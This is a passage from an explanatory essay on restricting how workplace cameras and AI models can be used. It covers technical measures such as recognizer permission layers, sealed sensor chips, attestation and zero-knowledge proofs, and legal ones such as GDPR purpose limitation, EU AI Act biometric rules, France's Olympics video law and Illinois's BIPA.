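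Jana, Molnar and colleagues, in *Enabling Fine-Grained Permissions for Augmented Reality Applications With Recognizers*, moved the layer into the operating system. Each "recognizer" detects one kind of object and reports it to the apps the user has authorised. A dance game can then receive the player's skeleton without receiving an image of the medicine bottle on the table. They analysed 87 apps and found that four recognizers would cover almost all of them. However, their face recognizer passes on a picture of the face, and a moving skeleton may reveal someone's gait.

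Apps still often get more sensor access than they need. Kim, Goutam and colleagues examined 17 augmented-reality systems and 45 popular apps, found that unrestricted access to sensors was common, and built a permission layer called Erebus. *PerceptFence* applies the idea to AI assistants that watch a user's screen, by filtering the content before it reaches the assistant. Its tests used artificial examples, and the paper does not claim that the filter prevents all leaks.

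A permission layer can restrict the routing contractor if the contractor's app runs on management's camera. It does not restrict the company that signs updates to the operating system, because that company can add a recognizer or remove the layer, as Meta could have done for NameTag. Outsiders usually have to trust what the settings screen shows them. Jana told a university magazine that companies have little reason to add such protection "unless you force them" (Alcalde, *Who Will Watch the Watchers?*, 2014).

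### A sealed chip

A stricter design puts the sensor, the memory and the neural network in one sealed package. The chip takes a picture, computes a map of the free floor, overwrites the picture and sends out only the map. If no connection carries pictures out of the package, management cannot get them by changing the software on its own computers.

Commercial chips tend to be more flexible than this. Sony's IMX500, announced in 2020, is a sensor with a built-in AI processor. It can output the results of its analysis without the picture, but it can also output ordinary pictures, and customers can load new networks into it. Such a chip restricts the operator only if somebody else locks these options.

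The restriction depends on who holds the update key, the secret number needed to sign new software before the chip accepts it. If management holds the key, it can install face recognition whenever it likes. If the manufacturer holds it, management has to persuade the manufacturer, and a police force or a court might do the same. A chip with no update key keeps its program permanently, including its security flaws. Designers could also require two signatures, such as the manufacturer's and the employees' representatives', so that neither could change the program alone.

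An employee looking up at the ceiling can't tell which program the chip is running. A laboratory could inspect a sample chip, but would learn little about the one in the corridor unless it could confirm that the two were the same. Someone with enough time and equipment might open the package and read the memory directly, but management could much more cheaply install a second camera next to the first.

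### Proving which program is running

Attestation lets an outsider check the program from a distance. It usually works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key k in each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its software. This is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one weight of the network.
3. The outsider sends a fresh random number n, so that the chip cannot reuse an old answer.
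4. The chip returns the signature s = Sign(k, hash, n).
5. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program that auditors have approved.

A signed update changes the hash, so the outsider will notice it at the next check. Management could still load a different program for one night and restore the old one in the morning. To expose this, the chip can keep a signed record of every program it has started since it left the factory.

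The hash identifies a program, but auditors need the source code to see what it does. They also have to test the weights, because a network trained to leak information looks much like an ordinary one. Attestation covers only the chip that signs. If the sensor is a separate part, management can split the cable and send a copy of every picture to another computer.

Most remote-attestation systems are designed for attackers who cannot tamper with the hardware, but a building's management has physical access to the camera. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail recovered attestation keys from Intel server processors by tapping the connection to the memory chips, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign false statements about what software is running. A camera chip with all its memory inside the package would resist this attack, but not every physical attack.

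### Proofs about a single answer

A zero-knowledge proof offers a similar assurance without relying on a secret in the hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment to the network's weights, a number that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the operator also sends a proof. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) writes the check as

Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π)

where A is the network's layout, x the input, y the answer, Com(W) the commitment and π the proof. The check succeeds if weights that match the commitment make the network produce y from x. It does not show that these weights belong to a network that anyone has audited, so somebody trustworthy still has to inspect them before the operator commits to them.

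In the corridor, the input is a picture that must stay secret. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a proof can hide both the weights and the input. The sensor would then have to sign a commitment to each picture, because management could otherwise invent a picture and prove that the answer about it was correct.

These proofs take a lot of computation. *zkComposer* (2026) measured an existing system that proves the output of a language model. On a machine with 192 processor cores, the model took 94.55 milliseconds to generate 64 tokens (short pieces of text), and the proof took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) presented a system that computes proofs up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system. *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs. Proofs for a network as small as Lu and colleagues'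 action network should take much less computation than proofs for a language model.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work of verification by checking only samples of the calculation. The operator commits to every intermediate value. The checker then follows a random path from the output back to the input and tests whether each value on it agrees with the weights and the values it was computed from. If one path has a 5% chance of exposing a false calculation, 60 independent paths have about a 95% chance.

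Even a perfect proof would do little to protect the people in the corridor. It shows that the approved network produced this answer, but management may also have run face recognition on the same picture. The proof is more useful to the robot's owner, who can use it to check that the contractor has not secretly replaced the routing network.

### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

The law can apply to the operator's other uses of a picture, whichever camera took it. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) trace purpose limitation to US privacy principles from 1973, which called for a way to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without the person's consent.

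In the EU, the principle is set out in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz, 2026) describes this as a two-step test. The organisation first asks whether the new purpose differs from the original one and, if it does, whether the two are compatible.

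Article 6(4) lists what to consider in the second step:

- any link between the two purposes
- the context of collection, including the relationship between the person and the organisation
- the nature of the data
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, which may include encryption or pseudonymisation

If management wanted to use the corridor video to find out who arrives late, that use would very probably be incompatible with the original purpose of routing parcels. Punctuality has little to do with that purpose, employees depend on their employer, and they could be dismissed as a result. Counting people to decide when to clean the floor is more likely to be compatible, especially if the software keeps only the totals.

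Funta and Kohlenz doubt that "machine learning" is a specific enough purpose, because it doesn't tell people what to expect. They also treat training, testing and using a model as separate stages, each of which may involve a change of purpose. Management therefore could not train a face recogniser on the corridor video by relying on a notice that mentions only "improving our AI systems".

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the principle "rather toothless" in practice. The organisation that wants to reuse the data carries out the compatibility test itself, and it can skip the test if people consent. Applicants for insurance or a job often have little choice about consenting. After data has passed through several companies, it may also be impossible to trace its original purpose.

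### When a vector counts as biometric data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so management might argue that the corridor's 32 numbers are not about anyone. Funta and Kohlenz explain that EU courts look at whether identification is reasonably likely with the available means. The same vectors could therefore be personal data for a routing service that has staff photographs and door-card records, but perhaps not for a thief who has neither.

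Biometric data get stronger protection. The GDPR defines them as data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. Article 9 generally prohibits processing them to identify someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A vector from a face recogniser clearly fits the definition. CLIP vectors that match one true pair in eight at a strict threshold are a harder case, because the regulation sets no minimum success rate for identification.

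The AI Act's definition is broader. It does not require unique identification, and it covers measurements of behaviour such as gait, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Act's definition of a remote biometric identification system, in the European Commission's *Recital 17*, applies "irrespectively of the particular technology, processes or types of biometric data used". A system intended to compare the corridor vectors with a staff gallery would probably meet that definition, even if the developer had trained the encoder only to steer robots.

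### What the AI Act bans, and from when

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act prohibits the use of remote biometric identification only when it happens in real time, in a publicly accessible place and for law enforcement. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police installing cameras with face recognition in a shopping mall to find wanted people. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* explains that selling such a system remains legal because the police may use it in exceptional cases.

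Member states can allow exceptions for finding missing people and certain victims, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in emergencies. Two qualified people must also confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The police can avoid the ban on real-time identification by waiting. Freshfields says that identification generally no longer counts as real-time if the person has probably left the place before the system processes the images. Searching yesterday's video is therefore legal under the Act, but it counts as "high-risk" and carries extra duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who search for a particular suspect in this way need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it for the first identification of a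 potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They may never search "in an untargeted way", without a link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a real threat or a specific missing person.

The ban does not apply to the building's management, because it is neither a police force nor acting for one. But face recognition in the corridor would count as high-risk, because the European Commission says this category also covers private property. Management would have to tell employees and their representatives before using the system, and assign trained people to oversee it.

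The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set new dates for the high-risk duties:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| ban on real-time identification by police | in force since 2 February 2025 |
| duties for remote biometric identification systems | from 2 December 2027 |
| the same duties for systems already in use by then | only after significant changes in their design |
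| the same duties for existing systems intended for public authorities | by 2 August 2030 |

A private operator that installs face recognition in November 2027 could avoid these duties as long as the design stays much the same. Adding people to the gallery might not count as a design change, even though it changes whom the system identifies. The GDPR would still apply.

### A French list of tasks and an Illinois consent rule

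France tried a rule that resembles a designated task. A May 2023 law on the Paris Olympics allowed software to analyse video from sports and cultural events that faced serious security risks. The software could look only for events on a list set by decree, such as abandoned objects, fires and dangerous crowding. The law prohibited biometric identification, the processing of biometric data and face recognition. It also prohibited automatically linking the results with other files of personal data.

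The cameras still recorded clear faces, so the restriction depended on the authorities obeying the law. The trial was due to end in March 2025. In April, the Constitutional Council struck down an extension because legislators had attached it to an unrelated transport law. The bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics then proposed another extension.

In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get a person's written consent before they collect a scan of the person's "hand or face geometry". People can sue a company that breaks this rule without waiting for a regulator to act, for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. But the law doesn't bind government agencies, and its list of biometric identifiers doesn't include gait, so a company that recognised people by the way they walk might not need their consent.

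### Applying purpose limitation to models

The GDPR's principle covers personal data, but a trained model may not contain any. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give the example of a hospital that trains a model on its patients' recordings to detect psychiatric illness from speech. If the model is anonymous, the hospital can sell it to an insurer, which can use it to assess the voices of people who call its hotline. The GDPR applies again when the insurer assesses a caller, but the original purpose of the patients' recordings no longer limits what the insurer does with the model. In the corridor, management could similarly sell an encoder trained on its employees.

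One proposal would allow organisations to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Anyone who trains a model on existing data, even anonymous data, would first have to find out what those purposes were. This is stricter than the AI Act, which lets the provider define the intended purpose.

The developer would also have to assess how others might misuse the model. If high-risk uses were possible, the developer would have to enter the model in a public register. An authority would then decide whether the developer may publish the weights. It could require "hosted access" instead, in which customers send their data to the developer's server and never receive the model.

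General-purpose models are difficult to fit into this scheme. The AI Act describes them as "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", a definition quoted in Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*. People put CLIP's training images on the web for many different reasons. Limiting CLIP to those people's purposes would make almost every use of it illegal, while defining its purpose as "understanding images" would allow almost any use.

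Some researchers object that data analysis is valuable because it leads to unexpected findings. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that people will be more willing to share their data if they know that nobody can use the resulting model against them. This seems plausible for patients who volunteer for a study, but less relevant to employees who merely walk past a camera.

A register and a wait for permission would also add to the burden on publishers of open models. Mozilla (2022), writing about the AI Act rather than this proposal, warned that placing the full burden of compliance on these publishers could discourage safety research. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that developers could still publish most models, and that independent researchers could examine the others through hosted access. For a camera, however, hosted access would mean sending pictures or features to the developer's server,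 an exposure that processing on the device avoids.

The proposal would also do little to limit face recognition. A developer who trains a face recogniser on data collected for that purpose can still sell it for face recognition, and management can buy it. The proposal matters more when someone adapts an encoder made for routing, but operators rarely need to do that.

### Technical limits as legal evidence

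The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they follow its principles, and a technical restriction can help. A chip's signed record of every program it has started would be good evidence of how management used the camera over the year. A sensor with 16 freeform pixels would be even better evidence that the camera had not identified anyone by their face, as long as the strongest available attacks had failed to identify people from its output. One attacker's low accuracy against a censored vector is much weaker evidence.

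None of this would prove that the operator complies with the law as a whole. The operator still needs a legal basis for recording people, and must inform them and delete the data on time. It might also have a second camera that the evidence does not cover.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act shows how a law could set a technical standard. It bans AI systems that foreseeably produce fake intimate images of real people unless the provider has taken adequate precautions. Under recital 12, precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" such images. The assessment of adequacy includes foreseeable ways to get around the precautions without significant technical modification.

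This standard does not apply to cameras, but legislators could write a similar one that does. Zhu and colleagues' colour settings would probably fail it if the operator could change them back, whereas a fixed phase mask with very few pixels might pass.

The law can also cover gaps in these designs, such as a second camera or an old archive of clear video, because it can prohibit the use itself. But somebody has to discover the violation first, and people near a camera can't see whether a computer elsewhere is running face recognition. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring operators to register each camera and the hash of its program, so that employees could check both and have reason to suspect any unregistered camera.

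Laws are also easier to change than installed hardware. If legislators allowed employers to identify everyone in their corridors, an employer whose cameras had never recorded a usable face would still need new cameras, and would have no old footage that could identify people.
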